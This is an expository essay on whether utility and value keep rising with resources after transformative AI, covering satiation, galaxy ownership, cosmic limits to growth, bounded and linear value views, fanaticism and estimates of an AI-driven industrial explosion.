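| 10 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |

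Producing ten times as much of the same ten products adds only 10% to utility. If the number of products also rises tenfold, utility rises tenfold. But a new product raises the ceiling on utility only if it does something that no quantity of the old ones could do. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't count, since anyone could have bought two loaves.

Trammell finds some support for the model in how people invest. Many buy safe bonds although shares earn much more on average, as if extra money would soon lose its value to them. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if extra money would keep its value. Both behaviours make sense if there will be more to buy later. In the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes that standard models typically understate how much growth improves people's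 lives. The financial evidence is only suggestive, though. Trammell acknowledges that people might also save because they expect to develop expensive habits or want to keep up with richer neighbours.

Trammell applies the idea to AI in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend nearly everything else on singers. That prediction would have missed the invention of new goods such as cars and smartphones. Trammell expects intelligent machines to keep inventing new goods, so utility won't hit a hard ceiling for an extremely long time. If new ideas get harder to find, research may take up a growing share of the economy, and much of a civilisation's spare capacity would go into finding uses for the rest.

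But people also need time to enjoy what they buy. The same essay points out that time, appetite, stamina and space at home are all nearly fixed, and that many people would pay to avoid watching a mediocre film. The model leaves out these limits, so in it someone can enjoy 100 products as thoroughly as ten. Once a person's day is full, a new product helps only if it is better than what it replaces. New products can therefore put off satiation for as long as inventors can keep improving the best hour a person can have, and nobody knows how good an hour can get for a human brain.

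### Rank and rivalry

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" in which machines do all the necessary work. People there might still want more. According to a summary of the book, technology can create expensive new needs, such as life extension, and altruists always have more suffering to relieve or more joy to create. Some people also care about their relative wealth, so a neighbour's larger yacht makes them less satisfied with their own.

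The yacht owner may never be satisfied, but that is no reason for a civilisation to gather more resources, because extra capacity can't raise everyone's rank. If every yacht doubles in length, everyone's rank stays the same. Basu (2024), in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, describes the wealthy as often caught in an endless competition for supremacy. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people judge what they have by comparison, and that social media has given them far more people to compare themselves with, so they can become richer and feel worse off. Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material desires are met. It might matter to people who care about rank.

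Power works similarly. Suppose each of two rivals has a chance of winning a fight equal to its share of their combined forces. With equal forces, each has a 50% chance. If one doubles its forces, its chance rises to 67%, but if the other follows, both are back at 50% and have spent twice as much. Trammell notes in a Forethought essay that the pressure to spend can differ between contests. Once both sides in a lawsuit have good enough lawyers, more lawyers may barely change the result. But in a war between huge forces, the larger side might almost always win, so extra weapons would never lose their value to either side.

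Two rivals in the same civilisation would do better to agree to limit their capacity, if they could enforce the agreement. Protection against outside threats is different, because it benefits everyone. Deflecting asteroids would take a tiny part of the Sun's output. But no amount of capacity would be certain to protect against a hostile civilisation of unknown size.

### A bigger moon or a longer life

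Around the start of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea of satiation to the singularity in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten. Some well-off people in Silicon Valley feared that anyone who wasn't extremely rich before the singularity would be stuck in a permanent underclass. Alexander replies that they will be fine even if a few oligarchs own everything. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander argues that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander thinks chasing a moon "20% bigger" than everyone else's would waste such an important time in history.

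He gave a plainer version in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market could become $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are today if 1% of wealth were redistributed. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and the government about 25%. Alexander concedes that a permanently richer neighbour might annoy some people, and that those who lose their jobs early could suffer before the growth arrives.

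Whether a bigger moon is worth pursuing depends on the utility curve. For someone with a million times today's consumption, another 20% adds less than two ten-millionths of the possible gain on the bounded curve. On the logarithmic curve, it adds exactly as much as a 20% rise does today, which many people would work hard for. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if utility levels off faster than a logarithm, or if moons are a luxury that people soon have enough of.

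*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has an epilogue in which people own galaxies. Alexander presents the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a picture of AI going well. In July 2026 a critic of the proposal argued that the stakes are "lifespans, not mansions". The critic agrees that mansions have steeply diminishing returns. But a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one, and a person can use negentropy to keep living and thinking. An owner of one galaxy would therefore have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than an owner of a thousand.

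Both sides assume that property claims would survive a singularity, which *On Owning Galaxies* disputes. If those claims do survive, the critic has a good point about the first few centuries of extra life. On Jones's figures, 100 years at today's American living standard are worth 600 units of utility. Infinite consumption would raise this to 700, while living for 200 years at today's standard would raise it to 1,200. In Jones's fuller model, with θ at 2, growth of 10% a year would justify accepting at most a 4.9% chance of extinction, and infinite consumption at most 7.1%. If the 10% growth also came with a halved death rate, the limit would be 29%.

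It is much less clear that people could use a whole galaxy this way. At today's average of about 2,400 watts per person, the energy the Sun will give off in its remaining five billion years would last one person about 8×10³² years, if there were a way to store it. The energy from a galaxy with a hundred billion such stars would last one person nearly 10⁴⁴ years, and physicists don't know whether atoms last that long.

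A person would also have to avoid dying of anything else first. Suppose someone has enough resources for T years, and a constant yearly risk h of a fatal accident. Then

expected years of life = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

If the owner has a one-in-a-million risk of dying each year, resources for a million years give an expected life of about 632,000 years. Resources for ten million years give about 999,955, and no amount can give more than a million. At this risk, a thousand galaxies are no better than one. The benefit of using extra resources to live longer is therefore limited too, unless the owner can keep reducing the risk, perhaps by storing backups in many distant places, and finds the last years as worthwhile as the first.

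Someone could use up a galaxy sooner by becoming a larger mind. Trammell suggests in a Forethought essay that some people might never have enough "experience size", meaning changes to the brain that let it feel more wellbeing at once. If wellbeing doubled each time a mind doubled in size, that mind could put any amount of matter to use. Nobody knows whether experience grows this way, and signal delays would make very large minds slow.

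### More people to provide for

Altruists can find uses for capacity long after they have enough for themselves. The Forethought essay imagines a utilitarian who can turn one unit of capital into one happy artificial mind. Suppose that x units spent on herself give her 10 × (1 − e^(−x)) units of utility, and that she values each mind at 0.1. She should spend on herself until another unit would add less than 0.1, which happens when

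10 × e^(−x) = 0.1, so x = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

If she has 1,000 units of capital, she keeps 4.6 and uses the rest to make about 995 minds. If she has a million, she still keeps 4.6 and uses the rest to make minds. She needs little capital for herself, but no amount would be surplus to her.

This depends on what kind of altruist she is. Someone who only wanted to end poverty and disease among existing people would eventually run out of things to do, but someone who wanted to create happy minds would not. Whether a trillion happy minds are worth a trillion times as much as one, though, is a moral question that we can't answer with utility curves for individuals.

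The population could also grow without any altruists. Sharing the Sun's output equally among today's people would give each of them about 2×10¹³ times today's average power. But if the population doubled 44 times, each person would be back to today's average. At one doubling every 50 years, that would take 2,200 years. Digital minds that each used as much power as a person does today, and copied themselves once a day, would double 44 times in about six weeks if someone could build the hardware fast enough.

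The analogy fails most seriously when population can grow, because a civilisation with spare capacity can add a billion people who all need somewhere to live, while a billionaire with more money than he can spend is still one person. If the civilisation's people chose not to multiply, the analogy would hold fairly well for their material comfort. A small part of the Sun's output could give a fixed number of people with human bodies and brains nearly everything they wanted for themselves, apart from social rank. The analogy would hold less well if they could keep extending their lives or enlarging their minds.

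If people reach satiation, they lose very little by sharing. On the bounded curve, someone with a million times today's consumption could give away 99% of it and lose about 0.01% of the possible gain. On the logarithmic curve, the same person would lose a third of everything they had gained since today. Today's billionaires give away too little to suggest that they have reached satiation, though some may want to stay ahead of the others.

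## Does value keep rising with resources?

One person's use for wealth may run out, but a civilisation can add more people or try to make each life better. Whether its total value can keep rising depends partly on physics, because a given amount of matter may support only a limited amount of value. It also depends on ethics, because people disagree about how much value a second flourishing galaxy would add.

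### Growth on a fixed number of atoms

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson worked out what today's economic growth would lead to if it continued. The calculation in Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth* starts with ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every 15 years. In 10,000 years the economy would double about 667 times and become 10²⁰⁰ times as large. Hanson generously lets it use all the matter within a million light years, roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would then have to support

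10¹⁰ people × 10²⁰⁰ / 10⁷⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰ people

at today's standard of living, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times as well, or some mixture. Slower growth only delays the problem. An economy that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), growth at Hanson's rate would reach one person's economy per atom after only 3,000 years. A jump in capability would make the limit arrive sooner. Hanson has suggested that the economy might one day double about every 15 days. At that rate, 667 doublings would take 27 years, and nobody could get further than 27 light years from Earth in that time.

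Hanson made his calculation in reply to fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, Caplan saw no reason why growth couldn't continue forever in simulations, with everyone presiding over a private utopia. He has a point, since a disk that holds a great film weighs no more than one full of static. But virtual goods need real computers, so a civilisation would at some point have to choose between running more minds and giving the existing ones richer worlds.

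Caplan responded to the calculation in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) by imagining a universe with one inhabitant and one very good virtual reality machine, in which anything the inhabitant thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

Jordan Amdahl, a reader, answered that satisfying infinitely many wishes needn't produce infinite wellbeing. Suppose the man satisfies his most important wishes first. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, but it rises so slowly that 10⁷⁰ wishes would bring it to only about 162.

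Hanson answered by asking what people would give up for such a life. The post with the calculation already had such an example. Someone at subsistence level whose utility is the square root of consumption would refuse a certain jump to today's average income, 20 times higher, for a chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and live 10¹⁴⁰ times better than subsistence if they all came up 1. Hanson doubts that any experience could be that good for creatures like us.

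The example depends heavily on the assumption of square-root utility. With logarithmic utility, the same person would want a chance of at least 1 in 108, which many people might accept for a life as a god. So a living standard of 10¹⁴⁰ may be less absurd than Hanson thinks, but in wellbeing it would be only 108 times as far above subsistence as today's average.

### Several world economies per atom

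Holden Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, looks for ways growth might still continue. If the economy grew 2% a year, after 8,200 years it would be about 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

Karnofsky thinks this is conceivable. If someone discovered an experience that the market valued at 10⁸⁵ dollars, or 10⁷¹ times the world's current annual output, the economy would be large enough once a single person had it. A person consists of about 10²⁸ atoms, and none of them would need to behave unusually.

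The difficulty is how good the experience would have to be. A risk-neutral person who valued their own life at one year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience. If one such person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, there would be a 90% chance that all of them would die. Karnofsky admits that risk neutrality is a doubtful assumption, and people with logarithmic utility would behave very differently.

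He then supposes, more generously, that the best second of your life is worth as much as the world's annual output, that every second of a "perfect year" is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, but correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years, each of these people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

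None of this proves that growth must stop, but Karnofsky argues that reaching such values would require people to understand what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it. They would then probably rearrange the galaxy and get close to the limit quickly, instead of growing by 2% a year for thousands of years. If so, a civilisation after a capability jump might soon be unable to get much more value out of each atom, and further gains would have to come from using more atoms.

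### Are atoms the right thing to count?

Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) considers a civilisation that turns its matter into light and stores its memories in patterns of that light. It concludes that this would only delay the limit, because a finite amount of energy can process information only at a finite rate. According to Sandberg and Manheim's *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), the whole volume of the Milky Way could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits. An economy growing at 2% a year would contain the equivalent of today's world economy for every atom after 8,100 years and for every bit after 15,600, so counting bits instead of atoms adds only about 7,500 years.

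In the discussion of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, Toby Ord pointed out that even if a region of space has finitely many possible states, nobody knows how valuable the best one is, or how fast that value grows as the region gets larger. He also allowed that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value.

Value could grow fast if there are economies of scale in consciousness. A mind that used a million times as much computing as a human brain might have far more than a million times the wellbeing. *On Moral Scaling Laws* considers how this could happen. Value rises in proportion to the number of parts in a mind if each contributes independently, but it could rise much faster if it comes from interactions between different parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a thousand parts form 499,500, so 100 times as many parts would give 11,100 times as many pairs. Value could also grow without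 larger minds, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists several ways in which digital minds might get much more benefit than humans from the same resources.

Nobody knows whether consciousness has economies of scale. If it does, the limit on value would be enormously higher, but growth would still reach it fairly soon. At 2% a year, growth would reach a limit of 10⁷⁰ in 8,100 years, and squaring the limit to 10¹⁴⁰ would only double that time. Signal delays would probably make it better to build many large minds than one the size of a galaxy. Once minds reach the best size, each additional one might add about as much value as the last, so value would again rise in proportion to resources.

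### The case for a finite limit

Sandberg and Manheim argue that the value anyone can create is finite, unless physics is badly wrong. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light controls a volume that grows with the cube of time, so between years 1,000 and 2,000 of its expansion, the matter it controls would increase eightfold. Annual growth of 2% over the same period would multiply its economy by 400 million.

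To show how little extravagant assumptions help, Sandberg and Manheim turn all the mass of the Milky Way into something valuable and work out the average growth rate over 100,000 years:

| What the galaxy's mass becomes | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium at its market price | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | 0.1% |
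| People who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.3% |

They also make a general argument about value. If the reachable universe has finitely many possible states, then any ranking of them all has a best state, which is a finite number of steps above the worst.

Some people say that one thing is infinitely better than another, but in a finite universe a large enough number does the same job. For example, someone might insist that no quantity of bananas could make up for a human life. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2×10⁴³ bananas, so anyone who values a life at slightly more than that many will always choose the life. The same trick works for longer lists. If there is room for at most nine each of A, B and C, someone who cares about A above all, then B, then C, can score every outcome as

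100 × A + 10 × B + C

One A beats nine Bs and nine Cs, because 100 is more than 99. (The general formula in the paper gives the most important good slightly too little weight, but a larger weight fixes this.)

Gambles are harder to handle, because someone might give up a small certain gain for an extremely small chance of a large one. Sandberg and Manheim reply that some probabilities are too small to matter. If you think an event has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of happening, and the best evidence you could ever get favours it by 10⁵⁰ to 1, you already know you will never believe it happened. They find it absurd to base a decision on such an event.

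The argument that value is finite is a good one, but the limit it gives is too high to be very useful. The 10¹³⁴ bits could store a number with 3×10¹³³ digits, whereas 100,000 years of 2% annual growth needs a number with only 861 digits. The speed of light and doubts about how good a life can get are what make such growth implausible.

Physics might be wrong, as it has been before, and Sandberg and Manheim can't rule out that a correction would allow endless growth. They think this is unlikely, because new theories have tended to add limits. Relativity brought a maximum speed, and quantum mechanics restricted what anyone can measure. Endless growth would also require several separate lucky discoveries. For example, the expansion of the universe would have to stop accelerating, and matter would have to last forever.

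In the online discussion *The Upper Limit of Value*, a reader put the chance that physics allows infinities at over 0.1%. Even a small chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, so it would seem to outweigh anything finite. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong "in very specific ways". That lowers the probability, but any probability above zero gives the same result. It may be better to question a method that lets a 0.1% chance decide the whole question. The same problem arises with finite amounts of value.

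### Is one solar system nearly enough?

If a civilisation already uses each kilogram of matter about as well as possible, it can add value only by using more matter. How much it needs for a near-best future depends on whether value rises in proportion to resources or has an upper limit.

On a linear view, the best achievable value grows in proportion to resources. The usual example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Forethought's *Better Futures* explains that the proportion needn't be exact, because there may be economies of scale. But the universe looks much the same everywhere at the largest scales, so ten huge regions should be worth about ten times as much as one.

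About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a linear view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. To be near-best, it would need to use at least 18 billion galaxies almost perfectly. These figures assume that travel between galaxies is feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so if the chance of ever settling other galaxies were well below 1 in 10,000, filling the Milky Way might be near-best even on a linear view.

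On a bounded view, value can't exceed a fixed ceiling, and a single solar system might get close to it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Most people would probably call this an excellent future. But it uses only one of about 10²² reachable star systems, so on a linear view, where value is proportional to resources, it achieves about 10⁻²² of what is possible.

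#### The fanaticism objection

Suppose you can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is nearly 10¹⁷ times as good as the utopia. Taking it would mean accepting a 99.999% chance that everyone dies and nothing replaces them.

Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, counts a decision theory as fanatical, roughly, when improbable outcomes dominate the decisions it requires. The problem is worse when outcomes can be bad. According to Forethought's *The Saturation View*, the total view implies that a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, if the remaining 0.00001% chance is of something good enough.

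This is a strong objection, but it may count against risk neutrality rather than linear value. Someone could believe that 10²² happy star systems contain 10²² times as much good as one, and still refuse to risk the one for a tiny chance of the rest. Baker discusses theories that allow this by departing from risk neutrality. MacAskill and Moorhouse rule it out by defining value through gambles: a future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction. Anyone who refuses the long shot then counts as having a nonlinear view, even if they refuse only because they dislike risk.

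Fanaticism gets worse if value rises faster than resources. On such "superlinear" views, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. Views on which value rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling are still fanatical, because a large enough gain can outweigh any odds against it. Changing how value grows therefore avoids the problem only if value has a ceiling.

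#### A ceiling for the whole universe

If value has a ceiling, it most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a ceiling would change almost nothing in practice. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can see and very likely contains many other civilisations, so humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total value. Over such a small range, a smooth curve of value against resources is almost a straight line.

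An example shows how straight it is. Let x be the amount of good in the universe, counted in common-sense utopias, and let its value be

x / (x + 1)

which can never exceed 1. Suppose aliens have already created 10³⁰ utopias. If humanity adds 10²² more, it raises the total value 10²² times as much as if it had added one, to within one part in 100 million. Both increases are minute compared with the ceiling, but only their ratio matters for choosing between them. The gamble is therefore still far better than the certain utopia.

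This argument would fail if humanity were alone in the universe, since the first utopia would then raise the total from 0 to 0.5. This kind of view therefore has the odd implication that whether humanity should be content with one solar system depends on whether there are aliens it may never meet.

#### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Alternatively, the ceiling could apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. On the same curve, one utopia would then reach 50% of the ceiling and nine would reach 90%, so a civilisation would need nine out of 10²² star systems to be near-best.

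But caring about the difference you make is different from caring how good the world is. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that someone who cares about making a difference and is averse to risk can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the rest of the world ends up with a value of 0 or 10. You can do nothing, or act to change the 0 to 11 and the 10 to 1. An equal chance of 11 or 1 is better than an equal chance of 10 or 0. But the difference you make by acting is either a gain of 11 or a loss of 9, so someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would do nothing.

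Supporters of such a ceiling also have to decide how to combine good things with bad ones, such as lives of suffering. They can apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately and then subtract, or subtract first and apply the curve to the difference. Suppose humanity can create either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 of good and none of bad. Applying the curve separately gives 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 for the first option and 5/6 = 0.83 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Subtracting first raises the first option to 9/10 = 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.83, so the first ranks higher.

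For a civilisation across all 10²² star systems, the choice makes an enormous difference. The figures below use the same curve and are rounded:

| Future | Linear view | Ceiling, goods and bads separate | Ceiling, bads subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect star system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 10²² systems, nothing bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One part in 10²³ bad | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| One part in 10²² bad | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
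| One part in 10²¹ bad | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| One part in ten bad | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

When goods and bads count separately, a tiny flaw can greatly reduce the total value. If just one part in 10²² of all resources goes to bads, that is still a whole star system of them. If a star system of goods gets halfway to the upper limit on value, a star system of bads gets halfway to the lower one, and even perfect use of everything else can't bring the total above 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such views are as demanding as linear ones, but in a different way. A civilisation needs hardly any resources to do well, but it has to eliminate nearly everything bad.

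That may be less strange than it sounds. If each star system had as many people as common-sense utopia, one part in 10²² would be a hundred billion people living in misery, and it isn't obviously wrong to think that this spoils a future. On this view, a civilisation with one perfect star system already has a value of 0.5, so it should expand to the rest only if less than one part in 10²² would go wrong, because otherwise the extra capacity would make things worse.

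The lower limit also causes problems. In a world with a thousand star systems of misery and nothing good, adding a million more would reduce the value by less than 0.001, while adding a hundredth of a utopia would increase it by almost 0.01. On this view, creating both would be an improvement, which seems terrible. Removing the lower limit avoids this, but then even smaller flaws can outweigh all the good in the universe.

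Subtracting the bads first gives the most lenient view, on which the future could be near-best even if a tenth of all resources went to something bad. But MacAskill and Moorhouse object that a tiny change can then make a huge difference to the future's value. If a future had millions of galaxies of suffering and just enough happy ones to cancel them out, it would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If the value of bads has no lower limit, extinction may also be preferable on this view. With the best future valued at 1 and the worst at −10,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outweighs a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of the best.

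MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only this narrow group of views makes a near-best future easy to reach, and that none of these views is very plausible. Their objections to the individual views are good. The narrowness of the group is weaker evidence against them, because views don't become improbable just because they take several steps to describe. The analysis also leaves out people who think that some futures can't be compared at all, and who may have no answer to how much of the universe is enough.

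#### A ceiling for each kind of experience

The Saturation View, on which near-copies add less and less value, implies another kind of ceiling. It places possible experiences on a map, with similar ones close together. Each good experience adds value to a small area of the map, and no area's value can exceed a fixed maximum. If two unrelated kinds of experience follow the same value curve, ten experiences of one kind are worth 0.91 in total, while five of each are worth 1.67.

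Forethought's newsletter explains that total value is bounded because there is only so much of the map to light up, so a gamble with a tiny chance of success can't have an arbitrarily high expected value. But nobody knows how large the map is, so the theory can't be used to tell whether one solar system is nearly enough. If the map is vast, value could keep rising almost in proportion to resources across many galaxies, as long as people kept creating new kinds of experience.

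The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. According to *The Reified Referent*, MacAskill answered that variety is part of the pattern of value in the world, not of anyone's experience. The post agrees with Thornley and rejects the idea that a pattern nobody experiences can matter in itself. MacAskill also concedes that the theory has hard-to-accept implications in very bad worlds. The theory counts good and bad experiences separately, so it may have some of the same problems as lower limits.

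#### Not knowing which view is right

Someone who can't decide between these views might average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with one linear view and two bounded ones, each with a probability of one third. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others, the average for the utopia is

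(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

A 54% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be slightly better than a guaranteed utopia.

Giving the best future the same value on every view is arbitrary, though. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about projects of a fixed size. It seems absurd that finding more galaxies should make a view that values galaxies almost irrelevant.

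MacAskill and Moorhouse find other methods more plausible, which make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the linear view. One is to assume that the views agree about small amounts of good. Suppose they all give the first utopia a value of 0.5. Filling the other reachable star systems then adds at most another 0.5 on a bounded view, but about 5×10²¹ on the linear one. Even if someone gives the linear view only a 1% chance of being right, it contributes about 5×10¹⁹ to the expected value and settles almost every decision about expansion. People who adopted a bounded view to escape fanaticism would still be following a theory they think is almost certainly false, because so much more value is at stake if it is true.

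## How fast could Earth and the solar system be rebuilt?

Settling another star system would require far more industry than exists today. The world economy now takes decades to double. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once machines can build more machines without human labour. A few have calculated how fast it could grow.

### Why workers limit growth

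A factory with twice as many machines usually needs twice as many workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra machines would have no one to run them.

An AI that could do all human cognitive work would remove this limit, since it could also control robots. Binder thinks the hardware is nearly good enough. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the missing part is a controller that costs less than a person. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock at a job that pays $30 an hour, it would do $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks.

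Workers would then be another product the economy makes. Growth would depend on how fast the economy could copy all its equipment, including robots.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

Imagine an island whose factories are worth 100 and make goods worth 150 a year. They use up 85 of this as materials and energy, and another 5 replaces worn-out machines. If nobody consumes anything, 60 is left for new factories, so

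growth rate = (150 − 85 − 5) / 100 = 0.6 a year

With continuous reinvestment, the island's industry doubles every 14 months.

A real economy has to balance hundreds of goods, because spare steel can't replace a missing machine tool. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies his method to American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. Binder assumes that machines do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. The table shows the doubling time in months as Binder adds complications one by one.

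| What the calculation includes | Factories run as in a wartime emergency | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Plus delays in building | 14 | 9 |
| Plus some output for people to consume | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, doubling roughly once a year. Tables for other rich countries give similar figures. In his figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time in an emergency from 11 months to 18, before any of the later complications. That is still extremely fast, but his essay plays down the effect by saying the rise would hardly matter.

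The first doubling would take longer, because the economy would have to shift towards machinery and construction. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from under 5% to almost 20%. In the second part of the series, Binder models this shift while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. If people reinvest half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

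Fuel is a more serious constraint than metal. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, had already used simpler arithmetic to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. American manufacturers own equipment and buildings worth about twice what they produce annually, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under AI management might reduce this to a year or less. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

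They add one stage before the robots and one after. At first, AI could direct human workers through phones and cameras, which they guess might raise physical output tenfold. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But unlike flies, these machines would also need to make everything else in the economy.

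Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, 13 doublings would take less than six years.

### How fast could power stations multiply?

New power stations take energy to build, and the energy payback time is how long they need to produce that much. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if everything else were free, a field of such panels could grow by at most a tenth of its size per day. The new panels would help to make further panels, so the shortest possible doubling time is

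10 days × ln 2 ≈ 7 days

Today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years in Binder's model, so an economy that ran on it couldn't double in less than 13 months, however good its robots were.

Much of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months wouldn't need such durable panels, so Binder designed a minimal system that lasts one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll it out on the ground and staple it down. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the whole system takes about 0.90 megajoules to make for each watt it delivers. One watt adds up to 0.0864 megajoules a day, so

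payback time = 0.90 / 0.0864 ≈ 10 days

Cables, converters and power lines account for nearly two-thirds of that energy, and the panels for only a sixth. If factories could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would fall to about three days.

The factories that make the film, metal and batteries also take energy and time to build, which raises the shortest doubling time for this version to about 16 days. For the other versions Binder considers, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

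These are limits on how fast energy production could grow, not forecasts for the economy. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has deployed at scale, and on a battery catalyst that must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Chips and robots need longer supply chains than plastic film does, and may take much longer to copy. With today's technology, even free energy would raise the fastest growth rate in Binder's model by only about 30%.

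### Thirteen doublings, then forty-four

Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts. Sunlight strikes the Earth at a rate of 1.74×10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ in all directions. The number of doublings needed to reach each figure is

sunlight striking the Earth: log₂(1.74×10¹⁷ / 2×10¹³) ≈ 13

whole output of the Sun: log₂(3.8×10²⁶ / 2×10¹³) ≈ 44

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) do the same calculation with natural logarithms in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They compare the average growth of world energy use since 1964, about 2.1% a year, with the recent growth of data centres, 15% a year. The table adds three faster rates.

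| Growth | Doubling time | Years to 13 doublings | Years to 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 1964–2024 | 32 years | 420 | 1,430 |
| Data centres, recent years | 4.6 years | 60 | 200 |
| Slow industrial explosion | 2 years | 26 | 88 |
| Binder's headline figure | 1 year | 13 | 44 |
| Very advanced machines | 1 month | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The Sun's output is two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but energy use would need only 31 doublings to grow from the smaller amount to the larger. Even an enormously larger resource therefore lets exponential growth last only a little longer.

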